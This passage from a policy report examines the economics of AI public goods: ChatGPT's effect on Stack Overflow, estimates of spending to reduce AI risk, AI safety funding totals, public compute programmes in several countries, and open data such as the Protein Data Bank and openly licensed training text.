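To separate the two, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, cover the same subjects, but OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, host university and research questions in mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then answered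 poorly. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison sites from the change at Stack Overflow, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all five sites equally.

In data from January 2022 to May 2023, posting fell by an estimated 15% on average over the six months after the release, and by about 25% by the end of them. The team's 2023 preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, had estimated the average at 16%. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound because some users of the comparison sites also had ChatGPT. Experts cut their posting about as much as beginners did, and readers' votes on new posts hardly changed, so the site was losing good posts along with bad ones.

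The decline since then has been far steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,336,266 new questions in 2022, 398,648 in 2024, 108,981 in 2025 and 12,322 in the first seven months of 2026. The July figure of 1,442 is 99.3% below the March 2014 peak. Not all of this decline can be attributed to AI. Poleg observes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that volume peaked long before generative AI and that users had complained for years about hostile moderation. The decline may also now be self-reinforcing, because people have less reason to ask questions on a site where fewer people answer.

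The public good has shrunk by less than the 99% fall in questions suggests. The archive of roughly 24 million questions remains readable, and asking a chatbot a question already answered there harms nobody. Early evidence was fairly reassuring. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Sharma and Li of questions posted up to 2023, which found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% while those that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

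Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, follow the site for three years after ChatGPT's release. They had an AI model grade the difficulty of a sample of Python questions. Basic questions fell from about a third of the sample to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude that the harder knowledge persists, but this is true only of its share, because the total number of questions has collapsed. If the same shares held across the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,700 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. The missing amount is the number of answers now found only in private chats that other people would have used. None of these studies estimates it.

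### Jones's estimate for existential risk

The most ambitious attempt to estimate the best amount of spending is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts from the $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of a life. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

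In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. Each dollar spent on reducing the risk removes less of it than the one before, and no amount of spending removes all of it. Under the baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The last column of the table below shows the result of changing one assumption at a time.

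| Assumption | Baseline | Alternative | Best spending, share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Part of that share removed by spending one year's GDP | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Weight on future people | None | One generation | 29.5% |

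Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

The baseline, however, fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones estimates that a person would pay $100,000 to eliminate the full 1% risk, so removing a third of it is worth about $33,000. The error seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which compares the value of the rest of a person's life with one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten years. When all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents at the baseline, so the optimal spending is zero.

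That weakens the argument less than one might expect. Undercounting the cost tenfold has the same effect as overstating the risk tenfold, so 15.8% is the right answer if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can still defend very large spending, but defending it at a risk of 1% requires either concern for future generations or a better reason than this model.

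The weakest assumption is about what money achieves. Jones has no data on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, so in the simulations he lets the figure vary evenly between 0% and 99%. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, nevertheless reads the paper as showing a more than thousandfold shortfall (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Even with the units corrected, the comparison would be flawed because the pandemic "spending" was mostly lost output. The AI equivalent would include the cost of slowing down, which doesn't appear in any grant budget.

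### The value of open-source software

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace open-source software that already exists. The Decoder's *Open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation* explains that they used one dataset of open-source code inside companies' products and another of code running on companies' websites. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses a package had to write its own, the total would be $8.8 trillion, with a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now if open source did not exist.

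The ratio between the two costs, about 2,100 to one, is a measure of non-rivalry. It probably overstates the value of open source, because not every firm would write its own copy if open source didn't exist. Some would do without, and others would buy from a company that wrote the package once and sold it many times.

The $8.8 trillion is the value of having all the code compared with having none. Since the code already exists, the figure doesn't imply that another dollar of maintenance would return $2,100. A funder needs to know how much one more maintainer would add, which could be a great deal for a neglected package used in thousands of products and almost nothing for a popular one with a full-time team. The data on which firms use which packages are more useful for estimating this than the total.

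### Counting the money

The third approach is to add up what people spend on AI safety now. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at $10 million to $50 million, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Recent figures are much larger but incomplete. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that the total on the website of Longview, which advises donors, rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026. Doubling that rise to cover the full year gives about $354 million. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20–40 million, which brings the total for the three organizations to $474–494 million.

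That sum may count some money twice, since Longview directs other people's donations. It also omits the largest donor, Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Coefficient Giving made 184 grants in 2025 and 46 so far in 2026, and estimates that about 70 of its staff work on AI safety. For the whole field, a rough guess from inside it is a few thousand people.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's funding and publications, finds that government overtook philanthropy as the main source of funding around 2023. It also finds that interpretability, which examines how models work internally, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The most likely explanation is that companies pay for much of the work themselves, through salaries that don't appear in lists of grants.

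People often compare totals like these with what companies spend on AI. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the four companies' investment plans after their first-quarter results. The three donors' money is about 0.07% of that $725 billion. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) make a similar comparison in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, writing that a "tiny fraction" of each dollar spent on capability goes to the institutions society needs to absorb AI.

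The ratio shows that the companies could afford more, but it does not measure a gap. The $725 billion goes mostly on buildings and equipment, while safety money goes largely on salaries, and there is no reason for the two to stay in a fixed proportion. If the companies halved the $725 billion and kept safety spending the same, the ratio would double. The gap depends on what additional safety money would achieve. If two fields each have $10 million but only one still has good projects to fund, only that field has a gap, even though both have the same ratio to the $725 billion.

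More spending on capability can raise the risk, which makes the next dollar of safety work worth more and widens the gap. But anyone who claims this must show it for the particular work in question. A fixed ratio, such as the one-third target in one version of the IDAIS statement, can still be a useful promise because outsiders can check whether a government has kept it.

Funders could also run out of good projects. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37–100 billion a year on all causes, then models how much of it might reach AI safety and how much the field could use well. If money arrives faster than people learn to use it, each additional dollar does less good, even while the risk stays high.

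### What firms supply anyway

Firms already supply a good deal of safety, because safe products sell, accidents are expensive, and a catastrophe would ruin the developer along with everyone else. Some people conclude that firms already supply the safety worth having. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, which means investors expect customers to pay for some kinds of safety. A public goods agenda should leave those kinds to the market.

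Shared danger can restrain firms as well. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, where a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. If the danger is great enough, pausing whenever capabilities get slightly ahead of safety is an equilibrium, and racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of danger both are equilibria, so firms that would be better off pausing may race because each expects the other to. The paper is motivated by a September 2026 call for slower development of AI capabilities from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. His call may be a sign that slowing down alone would be unprofitable, since a firm that could do so profitably would have less need to persuade the others.

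*Racing to the Precipice* poses a stronger challenge to the objection. Its model assumes that a disaster reduces every team's payoff to zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The teams therefore have as much to lose as anyone in the model, yet they still take the risk. Real disasters would also hurt outsiders, whose losses the model leaves out. The profit motive therefore produces some safety, and that amount is the starting point for measuring what is missing.

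### Estimating the gap for one good

Nobody can yet do this for AI safety as a whole, but it is possible for one good at a time.

1. Choose a unit that somebody could order and pay for, such as one test suite maintained for a year.
2. Ask what one more unit would be worth to each group of users, and add up the answers.
3. Find the number of units at which the next one would be worth less than it costs.
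4. Subtract what others will supply anyway.
5. Repeat with low and high values, and report the range.

The second step is the hardest, because users have reason to misstate what a unit is worth to them. The amount they will commit to pay in advance gives a low estimate, and the amount each would spend on building their own gives a higher one. The higher estimate tends to be too high, for the same reason as the $8.8 trillion figure. Harm avoided by outsiders is then added to the value for users.

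Suppose a suite of tests costs $2 million. Three developers pledge $1 million each towards the first suite, so the low estimate of its value is $3 million. The central estimate is $8 million, because four developers would each save $2 million by not building their own. Adding $12 million for avoided harm to outsiders gives a high estimate of $20 million. Suppose also that the second suite is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. A foundation has already agreed to pay for one suite.

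| | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the first suite | $3 million | $8 million | $20 million |
| Suites worth having at $2 million each | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Suites others will pay for | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Suites missing | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of the missing suites | $0 | $6 million | $18 million |

The ministry will have to spend more if its money crowds out other people's. If others withdraw $1 for every $4 it puts in, it will need $8 million to close the central gap.

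The range from nothing to $18 million is wide, but it is enough to decide whether to buy one more suite. That purchase would lose $0.5 million in the low case and gain $2 million in the central case or $8 million in the high case. A ministry that thinks the three cases are about equally likely should buy the suite, then count how many developers run it before paying for another.

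## Providing shared computing power

A university team that wants to build a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models may have the idea and the people but not the computers. Since the team plans to give the test away, it will never earn back the cost of renting them. Public compute programmes exist to support such teams. The computing time itself is a private good, so a programme should be judged by what its users release.

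Programmes measure computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of running time on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work.

### Buying, renting or accepting gifts

A public body can buy machines, rent time on other people's, or accept donated time from companies. An owner decides who uses the machine but pays for it even when nobody does. Georgia Tech, a public university in Atlanta, runs its own new supercomputer, Nexus, with $20 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*.

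India mostly rents its shared computing power. The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, asks cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip and takes the lowest. Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists AMD's MI325X chip at ₹169.20 an hour on demand and ₹85.50 an hour on a twelve-month contract, so the contract is cheaper for anyone who will use the chip more than about 51% of the time (85.50 ÷ 169.20). For AMD's MI300X, the prices are ₹168.22 and ₹148.00, and the break-even point rises to 88%. A ministry that can't predict its demand should probably rent the MI300X by the hour, if suppliers will have chips free when researchers need them.

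Donated computing time costs the public body little at first. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, relaying a story from Politico, reports that National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers, plans to give $100 million in computing credits to the Genesis Mission. The mission is a US government programme that uses AI to speed up science. But companies have the least capacity to spare when demand is high, which is also when researchers find it hardest to rent. Donated time suits short projects, but a ministry shouldn't rely on it for a test suite that needs rerunning on every new model for years.

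### Choosing users and setting terms

An applicant's type of organisation is a poor guide to what it will release, since a start-up may publish a useful tool and a university may patent one. Of the 190 projects India had approved by March 2026, 78 came from government entities, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 27 from academia and researchers (IANS, 2026). These figures don't show how many of the projects will produce anything that outsiders can use.

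A programme can ration its computing hours by price or by peer review. India charges users, but the state pays up to 40% of the bill, according to a written answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission* puts the subsidised price of an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for training models, at ₹92 an hour, compared with a winning bid of ₹153. Charging discourages people from booking hours they don't need. It also discourages the teams a public goods programme most needs to attract, because teams that give their results away have no sales revenue to pay the bill.

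Peer review avoids that problem by letting experts pick the best proposals. Nexus will allocate at least 90% of its capacity this way. But peer review is slow, and an AI model can be out of date within months. A sensible compromise is to award small grants quickly after a basic check, send large ones to peer review, and charge the commercial rate to anyone who wants to keep the results proprietary.

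The grant agreement should name the output and a date for publishing it. The output could be a test, a dataset, some code, or a short report that the idea didn't work. Details that would help an attacker should go only to a regulator. Holding back the last fifth of the computing hours until the team has posted a first version would help enforce the agreement.

The online register in IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists the applicant, the chips, the supplier, the subsidy and the date by which use must start, but not hours used or results. In one large grant, the state is asking for shares instead. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government will acquire 1–2% of Sarvam, a start-up that trains language models, in connection with subsidised compute. The treasury earns a return if Sarvam does well, but shares alone give other developers nothing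 to build on.

Safety work needs a reserved share because reviewers looking for novelty may rank a careful repeat of an existing test below a new model. Ten per cent would be a reasonable first guess. The programme could return unclaimed hours to the general pool after three months, and raise the share if it has to turn down good safety proposals. This would be a big change in some budgets. Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts India's allocation for compute at ₹45.7 billion, about 44% of the total budget of its AI mission. The website veda.ng describes a budget line for safe and trusted AI that works out at around 0.2% of the total, or ₹0.2 billion. Ten per cent of the compute allocation would be more than twenty times that amount.

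### The American pilot

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) brings together computing, data, models and software from public centres and private companies. The NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects and attracted more than 25 private partners, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

That month the NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the suppliers, run a single national portal, train users and move the parts of the pilot that worked into a permanent service. Many public programmes skimp on this sort of work, although a researcher who has never used a supercomputer may need help more than extra computing time.

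NAIRR still had no permanent legal status when MeriTalk reported on it, though a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it earlier that year. As a pilot, NAIRR depends on the NSF's budget and the goodwill of its partners, so a team planning a five-year project can't be sure it will still exist when the project ends.

In August 2026 the NSF added a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, run by partnerships of local governments, universities, companies and charities. The hubs will also train technical staff. Half the money would buy 25 million GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each, equivalent to running about 2,850 GPUs for one year.

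### Europe, Britain and India

| Programme | Capacity | What users pay | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US NAIRR | A pool from public centres and more than 25 companies | Nothing, if approved | Researchers, educators and students |
| EU AI Factories | 19 sites and 13 smaller outposts | Support is free for start-ups and small firms | Firms and researchers |
| EU gigafactories | Up to seven sites, with over 100,000 processors each | Bidding still open | Firms, researchers and public bodies |
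| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia superchips in Bristol and a smaller machine in Cambridge | Nothing, if approved | Researchers and firms with approved projects |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,231 GPUs by March 2026 | About ₹65 an hour on average | Universities, start-ups, small firms and government bodies |

The EU has two schemes of very different sizes. One, the AI Factories, adds AI services and support to the public supercomputing network. Kapoor's *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (2026) puts combined European investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027. According to Playtech's *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026), eligible firms can already apply for computing time through the European schemes, though not every site is running yet.

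Each gigafactory must have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest AI Factory, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Public-private consortia will build them, and the EU and 18 member states will jointly buy time on the machines. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the plan is to use up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. The state's main role is therefore to be a large early customer, which makes it easier for the builders to raise private money.

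None of this will help researchers soon. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, opened the call on 30 July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. It has since moved the deadline more than once, and Playtech gives the new dates as 3 December for the large sites and 4 February 2027 for the mid-sized ones. If EuroHPC picks the winners early in 2027 and they take the planned 18 months, the first computing hours will arrive in the second half of 2028. Much of the money is also uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's reporting, says only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now. The rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have not yet agreed.

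Britain chose to own its shared supercomputers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in its AI Research Resource, opened fully in July 2025, and a smaller one called Dawn runs in Cambridge. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Ownership lets the government reserve computing time for whatever it thinks important, including safety research, but the public bears the cost if the machines stand idle or become outdated sooner than expected.

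India offers the most useful figures on actual use, and they are discouraging. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) reported that users were running only a fifth of the GPUs on offer, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. veda.ng repeats a breakdown that the Economic Times took from an official letter to suppliers. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the programme had assigned 12,638 of them, and users were running 7,418. About 80% of the idle GPUs had not been assigned to anyone, so the bottleneck was more in finding and approving users than in getting approved users to start.

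By October an official was blaming low demand, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes the complaint that there is "not enough uptake" in India. The government will probably encourage suppliers to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates until uptake improves. This is a reasonable use of idle chips, as long as the contract lets the state reclaim the hours when Indian researchers want them.

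A second change in the same report looks riskier. Until now suppliers have borne most of the cost of idle chips, because the state only subsidises use. In the latest round, the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 more GPUs and hand it out as people apply. At ₹115 an hour, the average winning bid in earlier rounds, those 438 million GPU-hours would cost ₹50.4 billion, more than the mission's original allocation for compute. Prices may well be lower on a five-year contract, and users' payments would recover some of the money, but only for hours that people use.

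The demand visible so far is much smaller. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) gives a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, or about 39,000 each. The five-year purchase would supply 47 times that total. But the total must exclude some of the largest grants. According to veda.ng, Sarvam alone got 4,096 H100s for six months, or nearly 18 million GPU-hours if they ran continuously. The official register also shows ₹13.3 billion of subsidies. Dividing that by 9.3 million hours gives over ₹1,400 an hour, about nine times the full hourly price of an H100, so the two totals can't cover the same grants. Publishing the hours beside each subsidy would resolve the discrepancy.

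### What a million GPU-hours would support

Suppose a ministry has a million H100 GPU-hours to give out in a year. Supplying them would take 114 chips running continuously, or 143 in use 80% of the time. At India's on-demand price, the hours would cost ₹153 million.

As a first example, suppose a team wants to evaluate five open-weight models. Each run occupies an eight-GPU server for 50 hours, and the team runs each model three times to see how much the results vary. The tests take 5 × 8 × 50 × 3 = 6,000 GPU-hours. Allowing another 4,000 for debugging and abandoned versions brings the total to 10,000 GPU-hours.

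For a training run, a common rule of thumb is that the number of arithmetic operations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model learns from. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

An H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated maximum, would need about 58,300 hours. Adding 50% for trial runs and failures brings the total to about 87,500 hours.

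| Type of project | GPU-hours each | Number that a million hours supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small exploratory grant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation of five open models | 10,000 | 100 |
| Training run with 7 billion parameters | 87,500 | 11 |

The ministry will probably want a mixture. Thirty evaluation projects, five training runs and 262 small grants would use almost all of the million hours. Giving up one training run would free enough hours for eight more evaluations, with some left over. A 10% reserve for safety work would cover ten evaluation projects, or one training run and a few small grants.

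These numbers depend heavily on the size of an evaluation. If each took 39,000 hours, like the average Indian project, a million hours would support only 25. Tests of AI agents that work on a single task for hours could easily be that large. The ministry would need a separate budget for testing closed models, because a team can't run a model on public machines without its weights. The team has to buy access from the developer or persuade the developer to donate it.

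### Whether states should pay for data centres

Narayanan and Kapur, both affiliated with Princeton University, want governments to pay for shared datasets, translation tools and benchmarks (*On building and funding public AI, governments must be tactical*, The Indian Express, 2026). They are much more sceptical about data centres. Controlling the computers doesn't bring control over the models, data or applications that run on them, although governments usually defend data centres as a route to independence.

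The chips in Europe's planned AI gigafactories will still be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get them. Owning the building may give a government some protection if a foreign cloud company cuts it off, but the government will still need a foreign supplier for the next generation of chips. This is a serious objection to a programme whose purpose is independence. It matters much less if the purpose is to get safety tests published, since a test built on rented American machines is just as useful as one built at home.

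Critics also object to where the money goes. *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das, 2025) describes government orders as a big opportunity for Indian cloud companies. Fakti.bg reports that in Europe the public contribution covers only the AI chips, not buildings, staff or electricity, which means much of the money would go to chip makers abroad. Kapoor objects more broadly that the public carries much of the risk and supplies the power grid while private companies keep much of the gain. He would require developers to help pay for the grid and would open publicly funded computing to researchers and smaller firms.

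The state can reasonably buy computing power from a private supplier, just as a hospital buys a scanner, but it wastes money if it pays above the market price or funds machines that the company would have installed anyway. When a programme buys hours for named research projects, officials can compare the price with other offers. It is harder to tell whether a subsidy for a whole data centre has added any capacity.

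Idle machines are a better-documented problem. Narayanan and Kapur expect demand for running AI models to be so unpredictable that a fixed stock of computers will sometimes be too large and sometimes too small. India has had a surplus. In Europe, very few companies want to rent computers to train their own models, according to industry experts cited in a report relayed by Fakti.bg. The experts also objected to a rule that splits capacity equally between training and running models, saying demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for running. But Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that two companies want to take tens of megawatts of capacity at a proposed Czech site.

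Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's technology ministry, thinks the surplus won't last. He told a conference that the country may need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI spreads to millions of users (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). He may be right, but most of that demand would come from people using AI services, which companies can charge for. That would give companies a reason to build data centres, and the state a reason to make sure researchers can still get time on them.

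Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, asks what India would get without public money. He argues that global competition is already making computing cheaper, and that the chips India pays for will be out of date in a few years and close to scrap in about eight. He would rather spend the money on data in Indian languages, which nobody else is likely to collect. This is a strong argument against long commitments, including the five-year purchase. It is weaker against short rentals, because a research team that can't afford this year's price gains little from a lower one in 2030. Chips also don't always get easier to obtain. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer said that cloud companies had sold out and that Nvidia's older chips were also fully in use.

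Ellen Zegura, who heads the NSF's computer science directorate, gives the best reply to the critics. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* she accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful machines. She says the important thing is broad access one level down, because new people can try out disruptive ideas there. But she adds that researchers must stay "in shooting distance" of the top, or they will have no way to take a promising idea further.

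Much safety research fits her description. A team can use open models that run on a single server to develop a test, examine how a model works internally or repeat another group's experiment. But some dangerous abilities may appear only in the strongest systems, and no realistic public programme will train one. Even a model well below the frontier, with 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 4.4 million GPU-hours for its final training run, more than four times the whole grant in the example. Research on the strongest models would therefore benefit more from access granted by their developers than from a bigger public computer.

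To judge whether a programme is worth its cost, a funder needs to know how many computing hours it paid for, how many were assigned and used, and how long applicants waited to start. Counts of chips and projects can't show this. If chips stand idle while applicants wait for months, the programme should fix its approvals before buying anything else. If chips stand idle and nobody is waiting, it has bought too many. If the machines are full and reviewers are rejecting good proposals, there is a case for expansion, but the programme should first find out what happened to the people it turned away.

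It could do this by comparing applicants who just passed the cut-off with those who just missed it, since the two groups' proposals should be about equally good. A year later, it would ask both groups what they had published and whether anyone else was using it. Suppose 40 of 50 teams just above the cut-off had released something, compared with 35 of 50 just below it. The computing hours would then have produced about five extra releases, and the other 35 would probably have appeared anyway. If only ten of the rejected teams had released anything, the gain would be about 30.

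## Providing open data and models

Unlike an hour of computing time, which can be used only once, a dataset can stay useful for decades and serve purposes its makers never thought of. The best-known example comes from biology, where scientists had been sharing their results for almost fifty years before an AI system made them far more useful.

### The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape of one protein by experiment can take months or years. The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures found this way, opened in 1971 with seven and held more than 200,000 by early 2023.

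In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography called on authors to deposit their structures in the archive when they published, although they could delay the release by up to a year. By the end of the 1990s leading journals required the data to be released on publication, so a scientist who kept a structure back could no longer publish a paper about it there. Tying the deposit to publication, which every contributor already wanted, was an easy way to deal with free-riding without relying on generosity.

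Running the archive is also cheap. In 2019 three US agencies awarded its American branch $34.5 million over five years, or $6.9 million a year, while the European and Japanese partners have their own funding. The archive's managers assume that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000, which makes the whole collection worth about $20 billion. Like the $8.8 trillion figure for open-source software, this is the cost of replacing everything, and research grants would have paid for most of the experiments anyway. A more useful comparison for a funder is that $6.9 million would buy 69 new structures, so the American branch pays for itself if it saves the world's laboratories from repeating only that many a year.

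In 2020 AlphaFold 2, built by Google's DeepMind, predicted many structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 structures from the archive, together with large public databases of protein sequences. At $100,000 each, the structures would have cost $17 billion, which no company would have paid on its own. DeepMind said the training used computing power equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. Using 200 GPUs for three weeks comes to about 100,000 GPU-hours, or $200,000 at $2 an hour. That excludes salaries and earlier experiments, but even a generous allowance for those would be small beside the cost of the data.

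DeepMind gave back a good deal by releasing more than 200 million predicted protein structures free of charge with the European Bioinformatics Institute. But the archive that supplied AlphaFold's training data puts no conditions on how people use it, so it could not require DeepMind to share anything. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it withheld the code for six months and then limited the weights to non-commercial academic use. Others can remedy such restrictions by training their own models on the same data, as academic groups did with OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2.

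Protein folding was an unusually favourable case. The question was narrow, the data came in one format, and since 1994 researchers had run a blind test every two years that showed which methods worked. A funder shouldn't expect most datasets to lead to anything like AlphaFold. But it can copy the deposit rule and the common format, and pay for a shared test alongside the data.

### Text that anyone may use

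Language models learn mainly from text that developers have collected from the web without asking permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how good a model a developer could train using only text in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anybody use, change and share the work for any purpose. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code.

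The team spent much of its effort finding out what each licence covered. People often repost material under an open licence without the right to do so, and the team therefore left out several popular collections in which it couldn't trace the licence to the rights holder. For web pages marked with a Creative Commons licence, it checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept a little over half. It also removed duplicates, badly scanned pages, toxic text and personal details such as email addresses.

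The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. They did better on questions that required knowledge or programming and worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because the dataset has little casual writing in it. But Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better than both. These results show that open text can be as good as other text in equal amounts, but they leave doubt about whether there is enough of it.

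Website owners are restricting access to text that AI developers used to collect. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three common training datasets. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated collectors which pages to leave alone. In a single year, new robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted 45% of the text in C4.

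As site owners block data collectors, web text is turning from a public good into a club good. The change hurts careful developers most. A company that ignores robots.txt still gets the text, and a rich one can buy a licence, but a university that honours the file has to do without. Longpre and colleagues note that the restrictions also affect academic and non-profit collectors, whom many site owners may not have meant to exclude.

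So far, the loss from respecting opt-outs seems bearable for general-purpose models. The Swiss team behind Apertus, a public model described below, went further than most by applying opt-outs from January 2025 to web pages that others had collected years earlier. A related study, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025), tested this approach on models with 1.5 billion parameters and found almost no loss of general knowledge. The models got worse in biomedicine, where a few large publishers own much of the best text. This suggests that public money would be better spent on licences or deposits in particular fields than on another general collection.

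Weyl and colleagues would pay creators through collective bodies like those that license music. They argue that AI companies already have the figures needed to set prices, because the mixture of sources in a training run indicates each source's relative worth and scaling laws (formulas for how models improve with more data) indicate the total. This would probably work for dividing money among large publishers, but it would be less precise for individual writers, since the mixture reflects the worth of a whole source and gives hardly any information about one blog. Open projects have no sales to cover these payments, so a scheme of this sort should have a free or cheap tier for models whose makers release everything.

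Much scientific data is public but hard to find or combine. In 2026 the NSF awarded $83 million for data systems to address this. The two largest projects are a network linking data repositories to computing resources, led by the Morgridge Institute in Wisconsin, and a National Data Platform led by UC San Diego. Four other projects will turn existing tools into national services, and some smaller grants will fund planning. The total would fund the American branch of the Protein Data Bank for twelve years. Most of the money will go toward connecting and cataloguing data that scientists already have, so the systems' value depends on what scientists deposit. The NSF could increase that value at little cost by requiring recipients of its ordinary research grants to deposit their data.

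### Open weights and full release

People call a model "open" when its owner has published the weights, but the weights are only the end product. A full release also includes the training data, or exact instructions for rebuilding it, and the code for preparing the data and training the model. It usually includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

| What an outsider can do | Paid access | Open weights | Full release |
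| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep running the model after the owner withdraws it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapt it to a new language or task | Only as the owner allows | Yes | Yes |
| Check whether test questions were in the training data | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Retrain it with some of the data left out | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

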